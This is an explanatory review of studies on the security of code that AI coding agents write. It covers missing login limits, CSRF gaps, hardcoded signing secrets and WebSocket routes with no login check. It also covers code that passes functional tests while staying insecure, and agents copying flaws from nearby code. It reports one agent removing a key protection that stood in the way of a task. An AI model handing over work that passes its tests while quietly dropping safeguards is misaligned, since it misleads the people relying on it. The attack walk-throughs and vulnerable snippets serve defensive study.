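- The NIST prompt added a summary of the NIST authentication standard, which the researchers had extracted with Google's NotebookLM.
- The reprompting stage told the assistant to check its earlier code against that summary, list what was complete, partial or missing, and then fix the gaps.

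The researchers read the source code and attacked the running applications. They tried long lists of passwords, reused copied session cookies, sent forged requests from another page and inspected the response headers. Counting their results by assistant, out of five, gives:

| Control | Basic | Secure | NIST | Reprompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterized database queries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Logout clears the session | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
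| HttpOnly cookie flag | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Overall session timeout | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| SameSite cookie flag | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| CSRF protection | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Account lockout after failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Inactivity timeout | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Every assistant used parameterized queries from the start. These send the user's input to the database separately from the command, which prevents SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a form. With the basic prompt, however, no assistant's code locked an account after repeated wrong passwords, and the assistants usually left out rate limits, which restrict how fast someone can try passwords. Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 also stored passwords using a fast SHA hash instead of a key derivation function.

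Other experiments found a similar split. In December 2025 the security company Tenzai had Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Replit and Devin each build a shop, a forum and a file server. The abstract of its talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) reports 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, while press accounts of the original January post gave 69. None was an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. But @IT's Japanese account of the study, *5大コーディングエージェントの比較で分かった「バイブコーディング」の落とし穴* (2026), adds that no application had proper CSRF protection and 14 had no limit on login attempts. Claude Code had written a limit for the other one, but attackers could bypass it by putting a new address in the X-Forwarded-For request header for every guess. This header is supposed to give the visitor's address, but any client can set it. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* quotes Tenzai as saying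 that in almost all cases the agents "didn't even try" to implement such controls.

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 six successive feature requests, starting with a login system. The agents completed the series 12 times in total and never limited login attempts.

Andrew Wesie, chief technology officer of the security firm Theori, offers an explanation in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*. Well-documented flaws such as SQL injection are simple and take little context to fix, while a sensible rate limit depends on how many requests the service should expect, which often nobody has written down. More charitably, the assistants may have left out limits because Singh and colleagues' basic, secure and NIST prompts all asked them to "keep it simple". Many companies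 also limit login attempts in a gateway in front of the application, so a missing limit in the code isn't necessarily a vulnerability for them, but a novice who puts the generated application straight on the internet has no such gateway.

### Cross-site request forgery

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) takes advantage of the way browsers attach cookies. Suppose a customer has logged in to a shop and then opens a page that belongs to an attacker:

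1. The attacker's page contains a hidden form addressed to the shop's "change email address" function, with his own address filled in.
2. A script on the page submits the form.
3. The customer's browser sends it to the shop, along with her session cookie.
4. The shop recognises the session and changes the address. The attacker then requests a password reset and receives the email.

The usual defence is a CSRF token. The shop puts a random value in each of its own forms and rejects any submission without it. The attacker can't copy the value, because browsers don't let one site read another site's pages.

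Setting SameSite to "Lax" also stops this attack, since the browser then leaves the cookie off forms that other sites submit. After the NIST prompt, Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 both set Lax but added no tokens, and Singh and colleagues count them as unprotected despite this setting. Tokens would still help against an attacker who controls another subdomain, because Lax treats subdomains of the same site as one site. The attack test also targeted a change-password page, which none of the prompts requested.

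### What the NIST text and the self-audit changed

Adding the word "secure" helped little, and it mostly helped Copilot with Sonnet 4.6. The NIST text helped much more, and the second pass filled most of the remaining gaps. But the login systems built by Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 still had no CSRF tokens at the end, and CSRF was not in the summary these agents worked from.

The NIST text also made one result arguably worse. Copilot with Sonnet 4.6 ended sessions after 7 days with the basic prompt, 24 hours with the secure prompt and 30 days with the NIST text. The 30-day limit complies with the standard, which recommends it as the maximum at the lowest level of assurance, but it leaves a stolen session usable for much longer.

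Singh and colleagues' experiment is too limited to support their conclusion that reprompting is "strictly required" for a comprehensive defence. They give one result for each combination of assistant and prompt, and don't say how many times they ran each prompt. If each result comes from a single run, a second run could look quite different. Ong and Vikati repeated everything three times. With FastAPI, a Python framework, the scores for stated requirements were identical each time, but with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, Claude Code's ranged from 60% to 92% on the same prompts. Reprompting in Singh and colleagues' experiment also gave the assistants a second attempt. No comparison group got a second attempt without the NIST text, so it's hard to know how much the audit itself contributed.

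Some of the checks are questionable too. For the session hijacking test, the researchers copied a cookie from a logged-in browser into another browser and marked the application as vulnerable if the dashboard opened. Most sites with cookie sessions would fail this test, because the server treats whoever presents the cookie as the customer. The researchers also marked applications down for not generating salts explicitly, although the usual password-hashing libraries do this automatically and relying on them is safer. Flask sets HttpOnly on its session cookie by default, so it's odd that Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 produced applications without it after both the basic and the secure prompt.

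All 20 applications get credit for a logout that clears the session, but Singh and colleagues don't report whether a cookie copied before logout still worked afterwards. Trying such a cookie would have been a better test, and the applications might have done badly on it. By default, Flask puts the session in a signed cookie and keeps no record on the server, so the usual logout code can't revoke an earlier copy.

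### A signing secret with a default value

In March 2026, DryRun Security, which sells AI code review, published the results of an experiment closer to ordinary development. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, three agents (Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each built a web application for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game. They added features one at a time through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a team can review before merging, and the prompts contained no security guidance. DryRun's tool reported 143 issues and found at least one in 26 of the 30 pull requests.

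The pull request that added player login and saved games to the racing game caused the most trouble for all three agents. One recurring flaw was a hardcoded fallback for the secret that signs login tokens. In JavaScript, such a fallback can look like this:

```js
const SECRET = process.env.JWT_SECRET || "supersecretkey";
```

The server should read its secret from a setting called `JWT_SECRET`. If nobody has set it, the server uses the text on the right. This leads to a forged login as follows:

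1. The developer runs the application on her laptop without the setting. Login works.
2. The tests pass, because the server signs and checks its tokens with the same value.
3. Someone installs the application on a public server and forgets the setting. The server starts normally, and customers can log in.
4. An attacker opens an ordinary account and receives a token. On his own computer, he signs its contents with one common secret after another until he gets the same signature.
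5. He uses that secret to forge an administrator's token, and the server accepts it.

If the source code is public, an attacker doesn't need to guess the secret. Guessing is also easier because models often reuse the same secrets. Invicti, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, examined about 20,000 generated applications and found "supersecretkey" somewhere in 1,182 of them, about 6%.

The repair is to make the server refuse to start:

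```js
const SECRET = process.env.JWT_SECRET;
if (!SECRET) throw new Error("JWT_SECRET is not set");
```

Ong and Vikati asked for this behaviour in their prompts, and their scanners found no hardcoded secrets. However, Codex wrote its own token code in two of its six sessions instead of using an established library. They criticise the Python version for ignoring the algorithm named in the token, which could let in unsigned tokens. This may be harmless, because a server that always computes the HMAC signature rejects an unsigned token whatever algorithm it names, but a reviewer has to check this for every hand-written version.

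Theori, which sells a scanner called Xint, found the same weakness with newer models in July 2026. Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* covers 28 applications. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, built 27 small applications from scratch. The other was a large content management system that AI had rewritten to make it safer. The small applications had 23 critical findings, 11 of them under secrets exposure, a category that includes weak password storage as well as default signing secrets. In a Flask application, a default `SECRET_KEY` is as dangerous as a default token secret, because Flask signs its session cookies with that key.

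A default secret is exploitable only if the live server uses it. Someone who reads only the source code can't tell whether the operator has replaced it with a secure one, so some of these findings may involve defaults that no live server uses.

### Login checks that never run

DryRun's other striking result concerns WebSockets. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that the browser and the server can both send messages at any time, which suits a multiplayer game. According to Help Net Security, all three agents wrote correct login checks for ordinary requests and failed to connect them to the WebSockets. A simplified server with the same mistake looks like this:

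```js
app.use("/api", requireLogin);            // checks ordinary requests

server.on("upgrade", (req, socket, head) => {
  wss.handleUpgrade(req, socket, head, ws => {
    wss.emit("connection", ws, req);      // requireLogin never ran
  });
});
```

The first line installs middleware, which is code that a web framework runs before it handles a request. A WebSocket begins as an ordinary web request to "upgrade" the connection. In this design, the server passes upgrade requests to a separate handler without running the middleware, so anyone can open a game connection without logging in. An attacker can then play as someone else if the server accepts a player's number from a message without checking that it belongs to the sender.

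The WebSocket upgrade handler accepts connections without checking the token. The obvious test misses this because it only requests a page under `/api` without a token, and the server correctly refuses that request. A reviewer can miss it too, because a search for `requireLogin` turns up a correct function and a line that installs it. The fix is to check the token in the upgrade handler before accepting the connection, and the missing test is to open a WebSocket without logging in.

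The agents made the same kind of mistake with rate limits. Every codebase contained rate-limiting middleware, but no agent connected it to the application. By contrast, most of the applications in Tenzai's results had no limiter at all. Either flaw lets an attacker guess passwords without a rate limit.

Tenzai found another check that was easy to bypass. In Claude Code's shop, as @IT describes it, the function for deleting orders made sure that a logged-in user owned the order but skipped this step for visitors who weren't logged in. Code like this would have that effect:

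```js
if (req.user && order.ownerId !== req.user.id) return deny();
deleteOrder(order);
```

If there is no user, the condition is false and the deletion goes ahead. A test in which one customer tries to delete another's order still passes. The shop Codex built had a related gap. It let shoppers see only their own orders but let sellers see everyone's.

### Asking for security in the prompt

Agents leave out many security measures that the prompt doesn't mention, so an obvious remedy is to ask for them. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this with 100 specifications for web applications. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each built every application twice, once from the specification alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, including strong password hashing, CSRF protection, secure session cookies, security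 headers and no hardcoded secrets. The same set of automated scanners then examined all 400 applications.

The added paragraph reduced the average number of findings from about 20 per application to about 13.5. The statistical model puts the reduction at 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 40%, and the effect was similar for both agents. High-severity findings nevertheless increased:

| High-severity findings | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
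|---|---|---|
| In the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| In packages that it depends on | 198 | 344 |
| Total | 301 | 398 |

The agents met many of the new requirements by installing packages, and the scanners reported known vulnerabilities in those packages' dependencies. In 86 pairs of JavaScript applications, the average number of direct dependencies rose from 4.5 to 9.9, while the number of serious warnings per package stayed about the same. Some of the additions were pointless. In 38 pairs built from specifications with no users or accounts, 17 of the applications built without the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 36 of those built with it.

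Most of the added warnings came through three packages: a session store, a password-hashing library and a database driver. The vulnerable code was in tools that build these packages during installation, so a running application may never use it. Twelve applications met the same requirements with other packages and had no high-severity warnings, while the 67 that used at least one of the three had about five each. Andročec therefore suggests naming the packages in the prompt. This is plausible but untested, because the comparison came after the results were in and Claude Code wrote eleven of the twelve applications.

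The overall reduction should also be treated with caution. Most of it came from fewer findings about security headers, cookie flags and overly detailed default messages. The added paragraph explicitly asks for the right headers and cookie flags, which the scanners check, so the agents were told in advance some of what would be tested. The reduction also looked smaller for complex applications (26% to 30%) than for simple ones (37% to 41%), though Andročec does not consider this difference established. Each combination produced only one application, and nobody checked whether attackers could exploit the findings. The experiment also did not test an equally long paragraph about something other than security, so it cannot show whether the security content mattered or just the extra detail.

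Andročec notes that *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) found light changes to the prompt to be the most effective remedy in 360 controlled runs. Tenzai also tried general security instructions, an agent that adds security requirements to the prompt, and having the coding agent review its own work. These solved "a lot (but not all)" of the problems, according to the abstract at AppSec Day Israel, which gives no figures.

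### Whether fewer findings mean safer code

Code with fewer findings can be less safe, because a count gives a missing header the same weight as a guessable signing secret. An application whose only finding is a default secret has a lower count than one with five missing headers, but anyone who guesses the secret can become an administrator.

DryRun's final scans include a result that favours the agents, and it raises this problem:

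| Issues reported | Before the agents started | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy application | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Codex finished the allergy application with eight issues, one fewer than the starting code, even after adding all the requested features. So agents don't always make a codebase worse by this measure. But Codex's final version still had a flaw that let someone bypass a check with a temporary token, and it's impossible to tell from the total whether that flaw is worse than what Codex removed. The six final totals add up to 53, well below the headline figure of 143. That figure covers 38 scans, evidently of whole codebases as well as individual pull requests, and Help Net Security doesn't explain whether a flaw that appeared in several scans counts once.

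The choice of detector can determine whether a test finds any flaws. Ong and Vikati ran package checkers and static analysis tools, which search source code without running it, on all 12 of their applications and found nothing. But the same applications failed some of the 33 scripted attacks. None slowed down repeated logins, and two of Claude Code's three Next.js versions accepted program files where they should have accepted only data files. Andročec used several of the same tools and got about seven static findings for each Python or JavaScript application. The applications and settings were different, but a buyer who saw only one of these results could think the code was secure or insecure, depending on which one it was.

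| Experiment | How the testers looked for flaws | Confirmation | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Reading the code and attacking the application | Attacks confirmed some flaws | None apparent; university researchers |
| Ong and Vikati | Scripted attacks, plus scanners | The attacks themselves | None stated |
| DryRun | Its own AI review tool | None reported | Sells the tool |
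| Theori | Its own AI scanner | Check against the source code | Sells the scanner |
| Tenzai | Three static tools, its own hacking agent and Claude Code | People checked every finding | Sells a security-testing product |
| Andročec | Automated scanners | None | Declares none |

Theori's scanner made 8,827 detections. Removing duplicates left 513, and further checks left 434. The main text of Xint's report presents these 434 as proven exploitable, but its list of caveats describes them as "not exploit-proven" because nobody ran them as live attacks. The fairest description is probably "checked against the source code". The caveats also put the share of rejected findings at about 4%, but in the report's own figures for the small applications, the count falls from 260 to 196, a drop of 25%.

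The claim that injection flaws barely appeared holds for the 27 small applications, where they made up 3 of 196 findings. In the rewritten content management system, however, 41 of 238 findings were injection flaws of some kind, according to the report's chart. The low rate may therefore not carry over to bigger projects, though a single large application can't establish a general pattern.

The vendors have a commercial interest in these results. DryRun argues that pattern-based scanners miss the flaws that agents produce most, and cites its own tool's success at finding them. Theori ends its report by recommending its own product, Xint. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and the missing rate limits appear just as clearly in the experiments by Singh and colleagues and by Ong and Vikati. The exact totals deserve less trust because each company used its own product for at least part of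 the counting.

Rankings of the agents are even less reliable, because the results differ between experiments. DryRun announced that Claude left the most high-severity flaws unresolved, according to TechIntelPro (2026). In Singh and colleagues' experiment, Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, and Codex needed more prompting to catch up. Andročec found no overall difference between Claude Code and Codex. In Tenzai's test, the agents' totals ranged only from 13 to 16, and Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that "we don't really have a winner". The framework may well matter more than the agent. Ong and Vikati's agents met 92% to 96% of the stated requirements with FastAPI but averaged only 73% to 75% with Next.js, and about half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically.

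None of these experiments had people build the same applications. DryRun's "baseline" is a scan of the starting code, and Theori acknowledges that it has no human comparison and measures against an ideal of zero flaws. A hurried developer asked for the same simple login system might also leave out rate limits and CSRF tokens. A fair comparison would give developers the agents' prompts and a realistic deadline, and would not tell reviewers whether a person or an agent wrote each application.

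## Experiments in which agents change existing code

An agent that changes an existing login system, rather than building a new one, has to keep the rules that the rest of the code relies on, and often nobody has written those down. For example, the web framework Django is designed to take as long to reject a login for an unknown username as for a real one, so that attackers can't find out which usernames exist by timing the replies. Its password-checking function, `verify_password()`, therefore has to compute a hash even when an account has no usable password, perhaps because the owner logs in through another company.

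Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, deleted this function from a copy of Django and asked a coding agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, to write it again. In simplified form, the agent's version works like this:

```python
def verify_password(password, encoded):
    if password is None or not is_usable(encoded):
        return False                      # replies at once
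    return hasher.verify(password, encoded)
```

The function gives the right answer for every account and passes the functional tests. But it now rejects an account without a usable password faster than a username that doesn't exist, so an attacker can tell that the account is real and target its owner with phishing. The secure version computes a hash and discards it before returning `False`, which looks like wasted work to anyone who doesn't know the reason. Django's developers once made the same mistake, which is why the function is in the experiment.

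### Silent failures among 1,030 repairs

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for failures of this kind in code that agents had been told to make secure. They ran seven open-source agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks. In 85 tasks, the agent received a piece of insecure code and had to produce a secure version. In the other 65, it had to repair a known vulnerability from a real project, and the prompt named the weakness. After the researchers discarded 20 runs without valid output, 1,030 remained. Each went through four levels of checking:

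1. The code parses.
2. Its imports work and it passes the available tests.
3. Bandit, a static analysis tool for Python, reports no high-severity problem.
4. An exploitability score stays below 15 out of 100. The score rises when, for instance, data from a web request appears in the same code as a command sent to the operating system, and it falls slightly for safeguards.

Code became a candidate if it passed the first two levels but failed at least one of the other two. A researcher read all 252 candidates and confirmed 170 as silent failures. A second researcher independently classified 35 cases as real failures, partial failures or false alarms, and agreed with the first on 28.

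Bai and colleagues sorted the 170 failures into three categories. The largest, with 82 cases (48.2%), is omission, in which the agent leaves out a defence that the task requires. In one task, the agent had to fix code that built a shell command from outside input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but kept the call that passed the command to the shell. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. An attacker can still add a second command if the whole input fits within the limit.

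In 52 cases (30.6%), classed as introduction, the repair created a vulnerability that the original code didn't have. In ten cases, the agent wrote a secret such as a signing key or password directly into the code. The login or session logic around it was often correct, which makes the secret easy to miss in review. A signing key in the source code is as dangerous as the default secrets in newly built applications.

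The remaining 36 cases (21.2%) are inadequacy, in which the agent attempts a suitable defence but an attacker can get around it. One agent tried to prevent path traversal, where a user requests a file outside the folder he may read, by comparing file paths as plain text. Code like this has that weakness:

```python
if full_path.startswith("/srv/files"):    # also true of /srv/files-private/keys
    return open(full_path).read()
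```

Inadequacy had the highest average exploitability score, 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omission and 8.0 for introduction. Bai and colleagues suggest that a partial defence may be more dangerous than none, because reviewers see it and assume the problem is solved. The worry is sensible, but the score is poor evidence for it. The score rises when code combines user input with a dangerous operation, and 33 of the 36 inadequate defences were in code that handles input. Bai and colleagues also did not attack the programs to test which could be exploited.

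Only a few of the failures concern logins or encryption. Nine were in authentication code, and the agents introduced seven of those. Counted instead by type of weakness, nine failures involved weak cryptography, and eight of those were omissions. The most common form of omission was leaving an insecure call in place, and Bai and colleagues note that weak cryptography usually has a visible insecure call and a well-documented replacement. If these small numbers are typical, a simple rule that flags outdated functions would catch much of the bad cryptography, while flaws in login code would need closer reading because agents introduce most of them.

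All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 since replaced by newer ones. The three categories may well apply to current agents, but the rates can't be assumed to. Even for GPT-4o-mini, 170 failures in 1,030 runs is not a general failure rate, because the researchers chose later tasks partly to find kinds of failure they had seen too rarely. The cases aren't independent either, since in 107 of them at least three frameworks left the same weakness in the same task. The count also omits anything Bandit and the score can't detect, which probably includes sessions that stay valid after logout and keys saved in browser storage.

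### Feature requests in real repositories

Bai and colleagues mostly gave their agents small pieces of code and told them that something was wrong. SusVibes, the benchmark that contains the Django task, is closer to ordinary development. To make a task, Zhao and colleagues started from a commit that had fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project. They went back to the version before the fix, deleted the faulty feature and had a language model write a request for it that described what the feature should do and didn't mention the danger. They then ran the project's functional tests and the security tests that came with the fix, and kept the task only if three versions of the project gave these results:

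| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original feature, with the vulnerability | Pass | Fail |
| Feature after the developers' fix | Pass | Pass |

The middle row shows a silent failure, so every task has at least one known way to fail silently. The current version has 186 tasks. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

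SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57.0% of the tasks, the best result among 12 combinations of agent and model. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests, so 79.3% of the working ones were insecure. The other combinations produced code that both worked and passed the security tests in 3.8% to 12.9% of the tasks. All of them had a general reminder to consider security.

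Zhao and colleagues' benchmark contains only features that developers had already got wrong at least once, so it selects for difficult cases. They therefore go too far in concluding that users who accept code once it passes the functional tests will get a vulnerability around 80% of the time. The benchmark also can't be used to judge whether agents are worse than people, because it includes only tasks that the human developers' original versions failed.

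### Newer models on the same kind of task

The models in that experiment are old by now, but Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* is a leaderboard that applies a 200-task version of SusVibes to newer ones. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so it benefits when they score badly. Each agent tries each task once and has instructions to follow security best practices. Compagna, who writes up the results for the company, published the most recent figures in September 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column of this table follows from the two before it:

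| Agent and model | Published (2026) | Works | Works and is secure | Working solutions that are insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
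| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

The best secure score rose from 21.8% in March (Codex with GPT-5.4) to 36.9% in September, while the best functional score hardly changed. More than half of the working solutions from the strongest models still fail the security tests. Outside Python, *SecureVibeBench* tested five agents on 105 tasks from C and C++ projects, and they also struggled to write code that was both correct and secure.

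Small differences on Endor Labs' leaderboard mean little. The company leaves out tasks whose security tests are unreasonably strict, and its percentages are consistent with 179 scored tasks. Fable 5.1's lead over Astra would then be five tasks, based on a single run of each. Scores also change after publication. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had 23.5% in July, according to Compagna's *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), and 20.1% in September. The program that runs the model also has a large effect on the score. Endor Labs measured 29% for the earlier Fable 5 in Cursor but only 19.6% in Claude Code.

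Models may also have seen the fixes in training, because the fixes are public. Endor Labs looks for signs of this, such as a long comment from the real fix that appears word for word in the agent's code, and counts confirmed cases as failures. Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) gives scores with and without this correction. When remembered fixes no longer count, Opus 5 falls from 46.4% to 32.4% and Fable 5.1 falls from 41.3% to 37.4%, which Endor Labs later revised to 36.9%. The lower scores are a better guide to performance on private code, which the model can't have memorised. They may be slightly too low, because a model that remembered a fix might have been able to work it out without remembering it.

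One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved involved a flaw similar to the unprotected WebSockets in newly built games. Home Assistant, a home-automation system, served its error log, which could contain sensitive data, at a web address. The original code registered the log as a static file, which the web server delivers without running the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 read the login code, the static-file code and the tests before editing anything. It noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check" and wrote an endpoint that requires a login.

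SusVibes does not provide a reliable failure rate for login or encryption code alone. Zhao and colleagues report that Kimi K2 did better on cryptographic failures and Gemini 3 Pro on access control. But when they divide the access-control tasks by project type, the scores of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro vary between 0% and 50%, so some groups probably contain only a few tasks.

### Copying vulnerabilities from surrounding code

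An agent that reads insecure existing code for guidance may repeat its mistakes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents the same task twice, changing only whether similar code nearby was secure.

Their more realistic experiment used 20 tasks from five C and C++ projects. Each task involved code that once had a memory-safety vulnerability, which let the program read or write outside the intended memory. The researchers deleted this code and described what it should do. They used two versions of each repository, only one of which had the necessary safety check in similar code elsewhere. An agent succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old vulnerability no longer crashed it. Each agent tried each version five times.

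One task came from OpenSC, which provides software for smart cards. The agent had to write code that builds a file path, and a neighbouring file did nearly the same thing for another type of card. In one version of the task, that file checked the length of the path, and in the other the check was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol read the file in both versions but included the check in its own code only when the file had it.

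Across the 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time with secure code nearby and 42% with insecure code nearby. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points across the five models, which also included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Telling the models to follow the repository's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code or about security in general narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points.

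In the other experiment, three models wrote 96 small web backends from scratch in a folder next to other applications that they didn't need. The effect was much weaker. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure backends by 3.4 percentage points on average, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. Neighbours with flaws that couldn't occur in the new application made little difference, so the agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than become careless in general. A warning about existing bugs made the agents rely less on good examples as well as bad ones.

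### From C projects to login code

The 25 to 49 points may not carry over to a login system. Memory errors of this kind rarely arise in the Python or JavaScript that web developers write for logins. The researchers also chose tasks for which the repository had closely similar code elsewhere. Of 1,507 recorded vulnerabilities in their source, 804 were fixed within a single function, and 253 of those had sufficiently similar code elsewhere. The researchers reviewed about 50 by hand and used 20. Some login code also has close parallels. For example, an application may check permissions in fifty places, and an agent adding another check will probably look at the existing ones. But the application may have only one function that creates sessions or encrypts a file, so the agent would have no other example to copy.

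The C and C++ experiment also did not include a neutral version of each task with no similar code, so the gap between its two versions combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. Any code that compiled counted as working, so an agent could succeed with code that avoided the crash but did the wrong thing. This should affect both versions of a task, however.

The backend experiment's subject matter is closer to login code. Its security tests check for weakly protected credentials, such as plaintext passwords, in 16 of the 24 application designs, and for faulty authorization in 14. When the agent was told to follow the existing style, weak credential protection was one of the three types of flaw that increased most if the neighbouring code had the same flaw. But building a separate application isn't much like repairing an existing login. An agent making a repair has to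 read the surrounding code, as in the C and C++ tasks, and Sun and colleagues think this is why the effect was stronger in those tasks. Nobody has measured the gap for login repairs, which could lie anywhere between the two averages of 7.8 and 35.4 points, or outside them.

### What an agent's explanation proves

Sun and colleagues also asked three of the agents, in the same conversation, whether vulnerable C and C++ code they had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the exact vulnerability in 64% to 76% of cases. They had rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in 11.8% of its final messages, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

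This suggests that the models often had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. However, the researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so it isn't clear how often the agents would have falsely reported bugs in secure code. A developer would need to know that before relying on this kind of review.

In separate copies of the conversations, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way. In 75% to 79% of cases, the agents said they had followed other code, which had a similar vulnerability. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked for a reason produces a plausible one from the conversation, which already contained the other code. The model might give the same answer about secure code, or about code it would have written anyway. The comparison between repositories is much better evidence. Only the similar code differed between them, so the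 comparison shows that the surrounding code influenced the result without relying on the agents' explanations.

### Weighing the possible causes

The simplest explanation for silent failures is that agents aim to pass tests and stop when they do. This explains why the failures are silent better than it explains why the code is insecure. Results on the two versions of each C or C++ task differed by up to 49 points, even though the instructions were the same. On Endor Labs' board, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in Cursor passed the functional tests equally often, but GPT-5.5 produced secure code twice as often. None of these studies ran a proper test of the explanation, which would give some agents a visible security test and withhold it from others.

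Agents may also fail because they look only at the code next to the change. The Home Assistant task fits this explanation, because the solution depended on how another part of the program delivered files. But reading more code isn't enough. In the OpenSC example, the agent copied the flaw because it had looked at another file. In Endor Labs' tests, Fable 5.1 scored higher than Opus 5 even though it used tools such as file searches and test runs less often, about 42 times per task compared with about 75. Success seems to depend on whether the agent finds the code that enforces the rule and understands what that code is for.

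A lack of security knowledge explains only part of the problem. When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness each task involved, its secure score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. Naming the weakness evidently didn't show the agent how to avoid it in that particular code. Newer models may make better use of such a hint, since they can often point out the flaw afterwards.

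The best-supported cause is imitation of existing code, because when Sun and colleagues changed the examples, the results changed too. Bai and colleagues suspect something similar behind the 42 cases in which an agent left a dangerous call in place, but their experiment didn't test it. Imitation can't explain the session fix, where the existing code gave the agent a secure example, a key that JavaScript couldn't extract, and the agent made the key extractable because the new feature required it.

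That change removed a protection that stood in the way of the task, and none of these experiments was designed to measure how often agents do this. In SusVibes and in the C and C++ tasks, the researchers deleted the protected code before the agent started. Bai and colleagues began with insecure code, and they don't separate removed protections from other new flaws. A direct test would give agents a working vault and ask them to keep it open after a reload. Half of the copies would contain a comment explaining why the key must stay non-extractable. Researchers could then count how often agents made the key extractable with and without the comment.

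## Encryption code: what tests miss and what proof covers

The session fix exposed the vault's key without touching its encryption function. When an agent does write or change such a function, the obvious check is a round-trip test, which encrypts a message, decrypts it and compares the result with the original:

```python
def test_round_trip():
    box = encrypt("my private note", "test password")
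    assert decrypt(box, "test password") == "my private note"
```

This shows that decryption undoes encryption and very little else. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would pass. An agent could also put any one of these lines into the code that both functions share, and the test would still pass:

```python
key   = b"an example key, always the same!"  # one key for every user
nonce = b"000000000000"                      # one nonce for every message
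mode  = "CTR"                                # hides the text but adds no tag
key   = derive(salt, password)               # should be derive(password, salt)
```

With the fixed key, anyone who has a copy of the program can decrypt every user's notes. The swapped inputs in the last line do less damage. With a common key derivation function such as PBKDF2, guessing the password takes about as much computation as before. But other programs that follow the standard can't open the notes, and neither can a later version of the same program with the order corrected.

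### Why a nonce must not repeat

AES-GCM uses the key and the nonce to produce a stream of bytes, the keystream, and combines it with the message by XOR. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so applying the same keystream a second time restores the message. If the program encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, it uses the same keystream for both. Here are two four-letter messages, with each byte in hexadecimal:

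```
keystream                       9A 1F C3 70
"SEND"                          53 45 4E 44
"HOLD"                          48 4F 4C 44

ciphertext 1 = SEND ⊕ keystream C9 5A 8D 34
ciphertext 2 = HOLD ⊕ keystream D2 50 8F 34

ciphertext 1 ⊕ ciphertext 2     1B 0A 02 00
SEND ⊕ HOLD                     1B 0A 02 00
```

XORing the two ciphertexts cancels out the keystream and leaves 1B 0A 02 00. An attacker who knows that the first message was "SEND" can XOR it with those bytes to get 48 4F 4C 44, which is "HOLD" in ASCII, without needing the key. In a notes application, the known message could be a welcome note that every new customer receives. Even an attacker who knows neither message can tell from the final 00 that both end in the same letter.

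Repeating a nonce in AES-GCM also breaks the authentication tag. The tag depends on an authentication key H, which stays the same for as long as the encryption key does, and on a mask S, which changes with the nonce. For two messages of one 16-byte block each, without any additional data, the tags are:

```
tag1 = C1·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S
tag2 = C2·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S

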